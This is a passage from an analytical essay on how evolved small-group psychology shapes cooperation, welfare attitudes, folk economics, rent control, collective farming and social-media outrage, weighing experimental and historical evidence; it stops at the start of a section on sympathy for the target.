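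The groups Ostrom studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and most members were long-term neighbours. Her work therefore shows how far local cooperation can extend, but is weaker evidence about cooperation among complete strangers. The condition about government matters because officials can destroy local rules by overriding them. The users of these commons made most of their own rules, unlike members of the collective farms that some states imposed.

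### Gods who watch and punish

Courts and village monitors can punish only what somebody discovers. Someone who believes that a god sees every act and punishes wrongdoing has reason to fear punishment even when alone. If people in distant villages fear the same god, they also have some reason to expect honesty from each other. The belief could thus discourage cheating across a scattered population, as gossip does within a village.

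In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) used a game that allows undetectable cheating to test whether believers behave this way. A player has 30 coins and two cups, one for a stranger of the same religion in a distant village. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and then rolls a die with two colours. One colour means the coin goes into the chosen cup, and the other means it goes into the opposite one. Nobody else knows which cup the player picked, so no single choice can expose a cheat, but honest players should put an average of 15 coins in each cup.

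Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the study from 591 people at eight sites to 2,228 people, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. They asked participants whether a particular god could see and punish misdeeds. Participants with the highest score on this measure had 26 per cent higher odds of giving a coin to the distant believer rather than keeping it than those with the lowest. Someone who would otherwise have given the stranger 13 coins would give between 14 and 15. In a second game, where players divided 10 coins as they liked, the same difference in belief predicted up to 1.25 more coins for the stranger. Believing that the god rewarded people made no reliable difference.

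These are correlations, and people who take rules seriously may also be more inclined to believe in a strict god. Lang and colleagues tried to test causation by reminding some players of the god before they played, for example with religious images. These players gave distant believers no more than players who weren't reminded did. Lang and colleagues suggest that the players without a reminder were already dividing the coins almost equally, which left little room for improvement. That may be right, but the causal claim still has little experimental support.

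Belief in a punishing god had no reliable effect on how fairly players treated people of other religions in the die game. When the choice was between an outsider and a distant fellow believer, this belief tended to go with giving the outsider more at Christian sites and less at other sites. The samples were too small to determine why.

Historians of religion have also asked whether such beliefs helped large societies to grow. In 2019, Whitehouse and colleagues argued in *Nature* that moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached populations of around a million, in which case belief in them could not have caused that growth. Their study used Seshat, a historical database, and covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021).

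Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021), found that the original analysis had recorded belief in moralising gods as absent in 490 of 801 observations (61 per cent) where it was actually unknown. But evidence of belief usually depends on writing, which small early societies lacked. In Hawaii, for example, the database dated moralising gods to the arrival of Europeans who could write about them. The main result reversed when Beheim and colleagues moved the gods' first appearance in each region back by one century.

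The original team withdrew the paper in July 2021, as Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019) now records. In June 2022, Whitehouse, François and colleagues published a revised version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They reported that the largest increases in complexity still came before moralising gods when they used more data, corrected coding and a different statistical method. One member of the team had argued earlier in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics mishandled regions where an already complex society had brought its gods by conquest or diffusion. But Beheim and colleagues had also found their reversal in the six regions where this had not happened.

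The order of events remains uncertain because no statistical method can recover beliefs that nobody wrote down. Even if the revised analysis is right, its result is compatible with the experiments, since a belief that arose too late to explain a state's growth could still make its subjects more honest with each other.

### The Church and the family

Strong family ties can hinder wider cooperation, because someone with dozens of cousins to rely on has less need to trust outsiders and may owe those cousins any job or contract he can hand out. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* that the medieval western Church unintentionally weakened these ties.

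Their proposed explanation begins with the Church's marriage rules, which increasingly forbade marriage between relatives from late antiquity onwards. By the 11th century, the ban extended to sixth cousins. The Church also opposed polygamy. People had to look for spouses outside their kin, which made it harder for clans to keep their land and members together. Small households became more common, and their members sought help and protection in guilds, monasteries and self-governing towns, where they had to deal with people who were not relatives. Over many generations, such dealings would have favoured norms of fairness and trust that applied to anyone.

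To test this, Schulz and colleagues measured how long each population had lived under the western Church before 1500, and how strongly its traditional customs, such as cousin marriage and clan organisation, had bound relatives together. Populations with longer exposure to the Church tended to have weaker kinship ties, and those with weaker ties tended to trust strangers more relative to family and acquaintances. Diplomats from countries with weaker kinship ties also left fewer parking fines unpaid at the United Nations in New York, where immunity had for years let diplomats ignore them.

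Comparisons between countries can't rule out other causes, such as wealth or good government, so the researchers also compared regions within European countries, and children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. These comparisons hold present-day national institutions roughly constant. They don't separate the Church's influence from that of the Roman roads, towns and empires it spread along with, which might themselves have changed family life and trust. Neighbouring regions also share much of their history, so hundreds of regions amount to far fewer independent tests.

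If the account is right, the Church's rules weakened one set of small-group obligations, and people built other institutions to replace them. The merchants' judge, by contrast, recreated village conditions among strangers.

### Fairness in 15 societies

If institutions shape how people treat strangers, generosity toward strangers should vary with the institutions people live under. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) tested this with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Ghana and Missouri. Players divided a sum equal to a day's local wage between themselves and an anonymous partner.

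In the dictator game, the recipient had to accept whatever the first player gave. In the ultimatum game, the recipient could reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. In the third-party game, an onlooker could give up some of her own money to fine the first player three times that amount.

The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing them. This ranged from nothing among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri. Average dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money, and market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations. The statistical models predict how much offers would rise between a population that bought none of its food and followed a local religion and one that bought all of it and followed Christianity or Islam:

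| Game | Who can punish a low offer | Predicted rise in offer, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Nobody | About 23 percentage points |
| Ultimatum | The recipient | About 20 points |
| Third-party | An onlooker | About 11 points |

Punishment increased with community size. The model predicts that players in a community of 50 will most often accept any offer, even nothing, while players in a community of 5,000 will most often reject or punish any offer below half. Henrich and colleagues expected this because reputation is less effective in large communities, which therefore need more people willing to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off.

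They take the results as evidence against the mismatch account of generosity to strangers. If that account were the whole explanation, people in small communities should be at least as generous in the games as people in larger ones, but they offered less and punished less. A defender of mismatch could reply that villagers rarely deal with strangers and so draw a sharper line between strangers and friends. Rand's version, which explains generosity by habits from daily life, fits the results better because shopping and paid work give people practice at dealing fairly with outsiders.

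These results do not show that markets make people fair. Fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade, or something else, such as roads or schools, may encourage both. The researchers controlled for education, income and wealth, and the market result held up in a range of other checks. The religion result did not hold when they allowed for differences between continents, because only about one participant in ten lacked a world religion and most of those lived in a few places. Together, the measured factors explained only about a tenth of the variation in how much individuals gave in the dictator game.

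A game played for cash with an anonymous partner may also remind wage workers of a shop but mean little to foragers. Henrich and colleagues see this as an advantage because they wanted to measure norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. But a low offer from a Hadza player is no evidence of how fairly he shares meat in camp.

### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other public places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each said he had found the wallet in the street and had to hurry off. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of about $13.

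Employees emailed the owner about 51 per cent of the time when the wallet held money and 40 per cent when it held none, the opposite of what we would expect if only self-interest mattered. In three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, reporting rose further. Employees were more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is valuable only to its owner, so concern for the owner seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers think people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it holds more money.

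Reporting rates varied widely, from about three quarters in Switzerland to about one in seven in China. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these differences measured honesty. They repeated the experiment with about 500 wallets in ten Chinese cities, but also checked whether employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. Only about a quarter of the wallets led to an email, while more than three quarters were still there. Emailing a stranger takes initiative and a habit of using email for such things, and an employee who instead keeps the wallet for its owner is also honest.

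This undermines a ranking of countries by honesty, and therefore any attempt to credit markets or churches for the top countries' positions. It matters less for comparing wallets with and without money, because employees in the same country had the same customs whichever wallet they received.

People seem to underestimate this kind of honesty. The *World Happiness Report 2025* found that wallets in the experiments were returned about twice as often as people expected. It is therefore very unlikely that people return wallets because they think strangers are as reliable as friends.

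### Compensating for instincts or changing values

Institutions may leave small-group motives unchanged but channel them toward good results. For example, a merchant who pays damages to protect his future trade need not care about his victim. Alternatively, people who grow up with an institution may come to value what it requires and follow its rules even when nobody can enforce them.

The difference between the two readings should appear when enforcement is absent. Dictator offers rose with market integration even though nobody could punish a low offer. Henrich and colleagues also found that offers in the two games with punishment still rose with market integration after controlling for how readily each population punished. The children of immigrants seem to keep some of their parents' norms in a country with different institutions. This evidence favours the second reading, though a player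 who gives half to a stranger may be following a learned rule without caring much about the stranger.

Other evidence suggests limits to how far values change. In the public goods games described earlier, people raised in market societies still contribute less each round when nobody can punish. Richerson and Boyd point out that ethnic loyalties persist in modern states, and that Yugoslavia collapsed when those loyalties revived. They describe work-arounds as awkward compromises that are hard to achieve and easy to lose, which would be surprising if institutions had thoroughly changed what people care about.

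The readings are compatible if people inherit a readiness to learn and enforce their group's norms, while culture determines what those norms are and who belongs to the group. Richerson and Boyd propose something like this, comparing the social instincts to an inborn capacity for language, with which people learn different languages in different societies. Henrich and colleagues likewise describe norms as harnessing and extending an evolved psychology.

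Mismatch theorists should therefore consider that a rule that misfires may have suited a modern institution. For example, someone used to reliable shops might pay a stranger in advance on a website with no means of redress.

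## Do intuitions about sharing and exchange mislead people about welfare and markets?

In a democracy, voters help set the rules for markets and welfare systems that connect millions of strangers. If Cosmides and Tooby are right that voters judge those rules with heuristics suited to small bands, a law can feel virtuous but do serious harm, or feel dubious but do good.

### Why foragers share meat more widely than plants

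Foragers often share meat with the whole band but keep gathered plants mostly within the family. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this difference to luck. Among the Ache, a hunter who makes an honest effort comes home with nothing four times in ten, and his failures are largely unrelated to those of other hunters. Gathering yields are steadier, and people who gather more have mostly worked harder.

Suppose two hunters each have a 60 per cent chance of a kill on any day. A kill feeds two families for a day, and the meat doesn't keep.

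| | Each hunter keeps his own kill | The two share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average meat per family per day | 0.6 of a kill | 0.6 of a kill |
| Days on which a family has enough | 60% | 84% |
| Days on which a family has none | 40% | 16% |

Sharing moves some meat from days when a family has too much to days when it would have had none, without increasing the total. This works only if the hunters' bad days fall at different times, because if bad weather ruins both hunts at once, there is nothing to share.

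The arrangement also fails if one hunter stops trying. The other then gets an average of 0.3 of a kill a day instead of 0.6, and goes without on 40 per cent of days, as he would alone. A hunter therefore does better to help a partner who has been unlucky and to drop one who stays in camp. Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, suggest that a very long run of failures could be a cue that luck is not to blame. At these odds, a hunter who keeps trying fails five times in a row about 1 per cent of the time, and ten times in a row about once in 10,000.

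Pooling helps people who gather plants much less. If one woman brings home six baskets every day and her neighbour works less and brings home two, the first woman loses two baskets a day under equal sharing and never gets them back, because she always brings home more.

Meat also comes in large packages, and Boyer (2021) notes in *How People Think about the Economy* that this makes each extra portion worth less to the hunter, so he might give the surplus away even if luck played no part. Experiments with money avoid this complication, because money doesn't spoil. In *Social sharing and risk reduction* (2002), the psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and his colleagues compared money that students got largely by luck with money from a more predictable process. According to Cosmides and Tooby's summary, Japanese and American students were more willing to share the windfalls, and more inclined to demand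 a share of other people's, even when the effort was the same. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each student's general views on distribution.

These results support the claim that luck changes how people share. They are weaker evidence that the rule evolved among hunters, because students in both countries grow up with wages, lotteries and insurance.

### Unlucky or lazy

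The deservingness heuristic is a rule to help people who seem unlucky and refuse those who seem lazy. Cosmides and Tooby find it on both sides of American arguments about homelessness. People who want more aid point to job losses and mental illness. Opponents point to drink and drugs, which supporters of aid then describe as an illness. Almost everyone accepts the rule, and the two sides disagree about whether homeless people are unlucky or lazy.

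Petersen tested whether people think about welfare claimants in the same way as people they meet. In his memory task, participants learned about several individuals and later tried to recall who was who. People tend to confuse individuals they have put in the same category. Boyer reports that participants confused lazy claimants with people who cheat in everyday life, and unlucky claimants with people who return favours. They seldom confused lazy claimants with people who return favours, or unlucky claimants with cheats. The pattern held in Denmark and the United States and across political views.

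Aarøe and Petersen (2014), in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, describe a larger experiment, with nationally representative samples of about 1,000 people in each of the two countries. Each participant read one of three descriptions, chosen at random:

- a man on social welfare, with no further details;
- a man who had always worked, lost his job through a work injury and badly wanted a new one;
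- a man who was lazy and could not be bothered to look for work.

The participants then said whether eligibility rules should be stricter for people like him. When given no details about the man, Americans favoured stricter rules more than Danes did. Americans also associated welfare with laziness more often, while Danes more often thought of bad luck. When participants read either of the detailed descriptions, the difference between the countries was no longer statistically detectable. Both nationalities wanted to help the injured man and opposed generosity to the lazy one.

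This is good evidence that Danes and Americans apply a similar rule. The experiment can't show whether bad luck, work record or motivation mattered most, because the description of the injured man combines all three. Aarøe and Petersen attribute the agreement to an evolved psychology for detecting cheats. But Danes and Americans could both have learned the rule, since any society that pools resources has a reason to teach its members to distinguish misfortune from idleness.

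Culture still matters in practice, because voters rarely receive such clear descriptions and have to rely on stereotypes. Agreement about extreme cases also does not extend to every question of fairness. In another experiment, Americans and Norwegians chose how to distribute money in identical circumstances, and they differed significantly in what they considered fair.

People's judgements also depend on who they think the claimants are. The Niskanen Center's *How Framing Affects Attitudes Toward the Social Safety Net* (2018) discusses research by Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer, who argue that when white Americans perceive a threat to their position in the racial hierarchy, they become more resentful of minorities and therefore less supportive of programmes they think mainly benefit minorities. On this account, some complaints that claimants are lazy may express hostility to a group, and telling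 voters how hard claimants try to find work would remove only part of the opposition.

### One claimant and a hundred thousand

Danish politicians and journalists made two welfare recipients famous in 2011 and 2012. "Poor Carina" was a single mother whose benefits struck many people as generous, and "Lazy Robert" openly preferred welfare to low-paid work. Afterwards, about four in ten Danes changed their opinions on benefits, generally becoming less supportive. Aarhus University says Aarøe and Petersen's results confirm that politicians' strategy of using such cases works.

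In a camp, one man's conduct may be most of what there is to know about the people asking for help. In a national programme it is almost no evidence about the other claimants, since a programme with 100,000 claimants will include someone like Robert whether 1 per cent or 40 per cent of them are idle. The story can therefore act as a false cue, making voters who know about one claimant feel that they know claimants in general.

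Thinking about a single claimant also hides the mistakes that occur when officials apply a rule to many people. Suppose 5 per cent of the 100,000 are idle, and officials introduce a test that identifies 80 per cent of idle claimants but wrongly fails 10 per cent of the others. Officials would then stop benefits for 4,000 idle people and 9,500 who deserve help. A voter who pictures Robert failing the test may approve of it without realising that about seven in ten people who lose their benefits are not idle.

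The same habit can mislead people who want to help the poor into thinking that the most effective policy is to give money only to those in need, since none of it goes to anyone else. Boyer and Petersen cite comparative studies in which universal programmes did more for the poorest. Middle-class voters protected benefits that they also received and let the targeted ones shrink.

Suppose a country spends 1 per cent of national income on benefits for the poorest fifth alone, or 10 per cent on equal benefits for everyone. The poorest fifth receive 1 per cent of national income under the first policy and 2 per cent under the second. If they earn 5 per cent of all income and everyone pays the same tax rate, their net gain after paying for the benefits is 0.95 per cent of national income under the first policy and 1.5 per cent under the second. This advantage depends on voters supporting a much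 larger budget for universal benefits, a pattern that later comparisons covering more countries have found to be weaker than the early studies did.

### Boyer and Petersen's theory of folk economics

In 2018, Petersen and the anthropologist Boyer extended this approach from welfare to the whole economy. They use the term "folk-economic beliefs" for views about the economy that are widespread among people without economic training. Economists often attribute these views to ignorance, but ignorance alone should produce vague or random opinions, not the same few opinions in many people.

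Like Cosmides and Tooby, they think that cues trigger specialised mental systems for social exchange. A news story about trade or rents can supply those cues and give a person an intuition, such as a sense that somebody is cheating. The person then finds explicit claims that fit the intuition more convincing and easier to remember. Those claims spread, while claims that fit no intuition need schools or other institutions to sustain them.

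| Widespread belief | Proposed source | What the intuition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries' gains from trade are our losses | Rivalry between coalitions | Both sides can gain from trade |
| Markets and profit-seeking harm society | Preference for known partners of similar power | Customers can go elsewhere, which limits what powerful firms can charge |
| Labour is what gives a product its value | The feeling that people own what they work on | Capital and customers' demand |
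| Price controls have only their intended effects | Detection of cheats | Sellers may supply less |

The intuition can go wrong about trade. Suppose a day's work in one country makes either four coats or four radios, and in another either two coats or one radio. The first country is better at making both. If they trade one radio for one and a half coats, the first country can spend a day making radios and exchange them for six coats, two more than it could have made. The second gets a radio for one and a half coats instead of the two it would have given up to make one. Both countries gain, which does not happen when bands compete for the same hunting ground.

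The theory predicts that Americans will worry more about trade with China than with Britain, and hardly at all about whether growth in Vermont hurts Texas. A general ignorance of economics would not predict these differences, because the economic argument for trade is similar in every case.

Conversable Economist's *What are folk economic beliefs* (2026) points out that many folk beliefs are partly true, depending on the setting, and Boyer and Petersen do not try to show that every one is false. People can also hold these beliefs without acting on them. Someone can say that markets are bad for society and still look for the cheapest butcher. A voter who is wrong about tariffs is hardly affected personally by the mistake and gets little feedback that could correct it.

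### What the critics replied

The journal that published the theory also printed about thirty replies. Several critics said the theory was too flexible, because the proposed systems could be combined to explain almost any opinion. For example, most people feel strongly about cheats and owning what they have earned. If the theory relied on those feelings and ignored group loyalty, it would predict fierce opposition to tariffs and the welfare state, the reverse of what Boyer and Petersen set out to explain.

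Others questioned how widespread the beliefs are. In the 2014 European Social Survey, 40 per cent of Britons thought immigration was good for the economy and 36 per cent thought it was bad. Opinions on economic questions also vary with education, country and period. Boyer and Petersen can reply that intuitions only make some beliefs more likely to spread, but then they need to say how much variation would count against the theory.

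In *Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy*, Johnson proposes a rival account of zero-sum thinking, in which people treat money as more valuable than the goods it buys and have trouble seeing an exchange from the other side. *The Worst Economists in the World* describes later research by Johnson and colleagues in which people thought that many everyday purchases benefited the seller at the buyer's expense. Rivalry between nations can't explain that result, because a customer and a shopkeeper usually belong to the same nation, but it may still add to people's suspicion of foreign trade.

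The beliefs may also come from modern experience. According to *Folk-economics* (2018), people may extend what they know from their own market dealings to the whole economy. A worker whose factory closes after a foreign competitor cuts its prices has seen trade produce a winner and a loser. If she assumes the national economy works the same way, she may be wrong, but her experience is enough to explain the belief without an ancestral instinct. *Not all folk-economic beliefs are best understood through our ancestral past* (2018) similarly argues that present conditions of exchange explain some of the beliefs better than the ancestral past does. There would still be a mismatch between the scale of personal experience and that of a national economy, but it would not have begun in the Pleistocene.

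In *Beyond market behavior*, Andrews and Delton (2018) largely accept the theory but point out that societies also distribute resources through voting and power. People may have intuitions about those processes too, and a complete theory would have to include them.

Experiments support the theory's account of welfare, but Boyer and Petersen said that nobody had directly tested their explanations of hostility to markets or faith in price controls.

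### Rent control

Rent control limits what landlords may charge. Cosmides and Tooby think it appeals to voters because the tenant looks unlucky and the landlord looks like someone refusing to share. Boyer and Petersen add that a landlord who raises the rent without improving the home resembles a cheat, who takes a benefit without giving anything in return. In both accounts, people picture a home that already exists and overlook that the owner can choose not to let it.

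As evidence that rent control does harm, Cosmides and Tooby cite a 1990 study of American cities by the journalist William Tucker. Cities with rent control had higher rates of homelessness, while poverty and unemployment did not predict it. They argue that landlords build less and take homes off the market when rents are capped, and suggest housing vouchers as a better way to help.

Tucker's comparison can't establish that rent control caused homelessness. Cities are most likely to adopt rent control when housing is already scarce and expensive, and those conditions can themselves make people homeless. Counts of homeless people in the 1980s were also very rough. Richard Appelbaum and three colleagues re-examined the study in 1991 and rejected its conclusion, arguing that its data and methods were flawed.

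A 1994 change in San Francisco's law provides better evidence about the effects of rent control, though not about homelessness. Voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. In a 2019 study, Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these buildings with similar ones built slightly later. Rent control made tenants about 20 per cent less likely to move and helped them stay in the city. But owners of the affected buildings reduced the supply of rental housing in them by 15 per cent, by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping. The researchers estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5 per cent.

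Konstantin Kholodilin's 2024 review of 112 empirical studies found broadly the same trade-off. Rent control usually holds down rents in the homes it covers, but many studies also find higher rents elsewhere, less construction or poorer maintenance. The size of these effects depends on the law. A cap that exempts new buildings, for instance, gives developers less reason to stop building.

Cosmides and Tooby are right that rent control can hurt people its supporters do not have in mind, such as someone who moves to the city five years later. Their claim that it causes homelessness has much weaker support. Vouchers, their preferred remedy, also have hidden effects, because they increase what tenants can pay and may raise rents where few new homes can be built.

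The harm from rent control also doesn't show that voters have made a mistake. Tenants who already have a controlled home gain from the policy, as Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge in a footnote about renters voting in their own interest. Other voters may know that rents will rise elsewhere but care more about elderly neighbours being able to stay in their homes. To show that an evolved intuition is misleading people, researchers would have to find voters who want to increase the supply of cheap homes, tell them how the policy is likely to affect supply, and see whether they ignore this information when the landlord looks like a cheat.

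### Collective farms

Cosmides and Tooby's largest examples come from communist agriculture. On a collective farm where 500 workers share equally, someone whose extra effort grows 500 more potatoes gets one of them, so some people work less. Others see this and reduce their own effort, as players do in public goods games without punishment. Those who keep working grow angrier at the rest and resort to force where they have power.

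In the Soviet Union, families could farm about 3 per cent of collective-farm land for themselves. Cosmides and Tooby cite estimates that this land produced 45 to 75 per cent of the country's vegetables, meat, milk, eggs and potatoes. They say the soil was no better, and attribute the higher yields to people shifting their effort to land where they could keep what they grew.

Incentives surely mattered, but these figures exaggerate the difference in productivity. Families used their plots for produce that needs much labour and little land, while the collective fields grew most of the grain. Many private animals ate fodder grown on collective land. The state also paid collective farms low prices for much of what they produced, so workers had little to gain even if all their colleagues worked hard.

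The Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which killed at least 30 million people, is harder still to explain by free riding. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that diverting labour and other resources to industry caused about a third of the collapse in grain output. They attributed more than a quarter to the state taking so much grain that farm workers were too malnourished to work properly. The state based its demands on harvest figures that local officials had exaggerated.

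In 1990, the economist Justin Yifu Lin offered an explanation closer to Cosmides and Tooby's. Until 1958, members could leave a collective, so hard workers could threaten to go if others shirked. When the state made membership compulsory, they lost this threat and effort fell. This resembles the change from a repeated game to a one-shot game. In 1992, Lin found that the return to household farming accounted for about half of the growth in China's crop output between 1978 and 1984, which is strong evidence that incentives mattered.

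These cases show that people work less when strangers share the proceeds and nobody can leave. We would expect this from ordinary self-interest, without any theory of ancestral bands. Cosmides and Tooby's distinctive claim is that moral anger at shirkers helped make communist governments so brutal. This may be true, but those governments also used terror to seize grain and destroy opponents, and we can't separate these motives using the farming figures.

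### The Shuar sugar-cane project

The anthropologist Michael Price studied a smaller collective project among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. A group of men agreed to clear fields with machetes, grow sugar cane and share the proceeds equally. They also agreed on fines for anyone who missed a work session. When Price asked how large the fines should be, the men who had worked more wanted larger ones.

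Attendance dwindled until the project failed. Cosmides and Tooby blame the timing of the fines, which the group planned to deduct from each man's profit after the harvest. This meant that the penalty weakened just as absences put the harvest at risk. A fine of 10 would cost a man 9 on average if he thought the harvest had a 90 per cent chance of success, but only 2 if absences reduced that chance to 20 per cent. By contrast, some of the lasting commons that Ostrom studied punished offenders promptly.

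Their explanation is plausible, but the men may also have found better uses for their time or expected a poor price for the cane. One project with no comparison group can't separate these possibilities.

The case also does not fit the mismatch hypothesis well. The men knew each other, saw who turned up, and lived in a society with strong norms of sharing, yet the project failed. Cosmides and Tooby argue that collective labour works best in forager-sized parties of three to seven, but other foragers organised hunts of several hundred people. The timing and certainty of rewards and penalties may matter more than the number of workers.

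### When the argument turns against markets

Cosmides and Tooby suggest that private exchange may be a good heuristic for mass societies. Two people who trade freely need to know only their own preferences, and each will refuse a deal that makes them worse off. No central planner could collect as much information about what millions of people want. Cosmides and Tooby add conditions, including consent, no fraud, and few effects on anyone else.

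A voluntary deal can feel fair even when it harms other people. Suppose a factory and its customer each gain 100 units of welfare from a sale, while smoke from the factory makes a million other people each lose a thousandth of a unit. The buyer and seller gain 200 units together, and everyone else loses 1,000. In a small camp, people who suffered from the smoke would complain to those responsible, but in a large city no single victim loses enough to make complaining worthwhile. People who intuitively approve of any deal between willing partners therefore miss harm that is large in total but spread across many victims.

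People can make a similar mistake about whether wealth was earned. Where everyone starts with much the same tools, a person with more food has often worked harder. A large fortune may instead come from an inheritance or a rise in land prices, so voters who take it as proof of effort can be misled. In one experiment, participants' median recommended pay was $500,000 for a chief executive who added $12 million to yearly profits and $200,000 for one who added $500,000. They rewarded contribution, but far less than in proportion. The answers don't show whether participants misunderstood how companies work or had a considered view about how much anyone should earn.

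Boyer describes two attempts to derive a political programme from evolved psychology. The economist Paul Rubin emphasised people's readiness to trade and choose their partners, and concluded that evolved psychology favours free markets. The philosopher Peter Singer emphasised sharing and mutual help, and concluded that it favours generous welfare. Boyer thinks both describe real motives. A policy's appeal to one of these motives therefore does not show whether the policy works. Settling that requires evidence such as the San Francisco study.

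## Why does outrage that polices a small group escalate on social media?

Voters who are angry at an idle claimant or a greedy landlord can usually do little until the next election, but on social media everyone who sees a post can rebuke a named person within seconds. Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, combined with a wish to blame or punish. It may have helped small groups keep order, but it can have very different results in a group of hundreds of thousands.

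### Punishment in a small group

When someone punishes a cheat, everyone else benefits if the cheat behaves better, but only the punisher spends the effort and risks retaliation. In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish anyway. Groups of four played a public goods game in which a player could pay 1 to take 3 from someone else in the group. Partners changed every round and never met again, so only strangers to the punisher could gain if the punished player improved. More than four in five players still punished somebody at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. With punishment available, contributions rose from round to round instead of falling. But the experiment by Wu and colleagues showed that fines do not always work this well.

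Fehr and Gächter's players had lost money to the people they punished. In third-party punishment, the punisher has not been harmed, which makes the behaviour harder to explain. Punishing a cheat may improve the punisher's reputation. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a two-stage game. In the first stage, a player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share with another person. In the second, a new partner decided how much money to entrust to that player. Partners entrusted more to players who had punished, and those players did return more, so punishment was a reliable signal of trustworthiness. It was a much weaker signal when players could show their good character by helping the victim instead.

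Later experiments also found that punishment is a weaker signal than help. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82 per cent of participants preferred a partner who had compensated the victim. But participants trusted people who punished on someone else's behalf more than those who punished a wrong done to themselves. According to *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both punishing and helping when somebody was watching, but the increase was larger for helping.

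*Both Loved and Feared* cites evidence that third-party punishment promotes cooperation even when it is only verbal. A scolding in a forager camp could therefore have worked much like a fine in a laboratory experiment, and an angry reply online is also a verbal punishment.

### What platforms change

The psychologist Molly Crockett (2017), in *Moral outrage in the digital age*, argues that digital media show people more moral violations, make outrage easier to express and increase its personal rewards. She traces outrage to small foraging groups, according to the Oxford Martin School's *'Moral outrage in the digital age' with Prof Molly Crockett* (2017). Researchers had barely begun to test her predictions about digital media when she published them.

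Some evidence suggests that people see more moral violations online. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, cite a survey of North American adults who learned about more immoral acts online than in person or from print, television and radio. The online ones also made them angrier. Robertson and colleagues compare posts about immoral acts to fast food, which exaggerates qualities that people evolved to seek out.

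The posts also come from an unusual minority. On Twitter (now X), 10 per cent of users wrote 97 per cent of the political posts, about 290 times as much per head as everyone else. Like the story of Lazy Robert, daily online reports of theft can be a false cue, because a platform with millions of users will always produce some reports, however honest the reader's neighbours are.

The second change is that punishing people has become less risky. Crockett points out in Thrive Global's *A Yale Neuroscientist on Outrage in the Social Media Age* that shaming a stranger on a deserted street is much riskier than joining thousands of people online. In a small group, that risk leads to too little punishment, because everyone would prefer somebody else to confront the cheat. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* argues that social media help to solve this problem by making norms easier to enforce. But the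 risk also gave people a reason to ignore minor offences. Some risk remains online, where harassment is common and falls more heavily on women and minorities.

Social media platforms display approval as counts of likes and shares, which arrive unpredictably. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How digital media fuels moral outrage*, Crockett says unpredictable rewards are especially likely to create habits. She suggests that people who habitually shame others online may express outrage without feeling it, just as habitual snackers eat without being hungry.

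Rewards could also make punishment less effective. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, let one player keep $20 or split it equally with another, while a third could punish the first by taking some of their money. In a 12-round version, some punishers earned a five-cent bonus each time they punished. Paid punishers punished selfish players more often than unpaid ones did (72 per cent of the time instead of 51), but they also more often punished players who had shared (23 per cent instead of 8). Sharing fell as soon as players learned that the punisher was paid, before anyone had punished them.

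Alam and Rai think payment made the punisher's motives unclear, so people no longer took punishment as a sign of what they ought to do. If likes have a similar effect, people may dismiss a justified rebuke as a bid for attention. But these experiments did not test likes, and a target who suspects her critics' motives may still change her behaviour to avoid their criticism.

### From ten rebukes to 3,000

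The size of the audience alone can turn reasonable criticism into a pile-on. If ten members of a band of 30 rebuke a man for keeping meat for himself, a third of the band has criticized him. If 300,000 people see an offensive post and one in a hundred rebukes its author, she receives 3,000 rebukes. Each viewer is about 33 times less likely to speak up than a member of the band, yet she hears from 300 times as many people as he does. For her to receive only ten rebukes, just one viewer in 30,000 could speak up.

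Outrage that polices a small group escalates on social media because the scale has changed. Each critic decides only on their own reply, and nobody sets the total penalty the way a court would.

Members of a band can stop criticizing someone once others have said enough, because they hear each other. Online, critics may find out too late that others have already responded. Suppose the 300,000 people see the post at a steady rate over an hour, with 50 of them starting a rebuke each minute, and each rebuke takes a minute to write. Fifty people will have started before the first rebuke appears, so the person who posted would get 50 rebukes even if nobody who saw one went on to start another.

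*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a few early critics can lead others who see their comments to join in, which makes the group more visible and draws in more people. Punishment could then exceed the level that does the most good.

Before flying to South Africa in 2013, a woman with 170 Twitter followers posted a joke about AIDS, Africa and being white. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds* reports that tens of thousands of outraged replies followed. Her employer fired her. Most of her critics could not have known when they replied how many others would too.

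### Sympathy for the target

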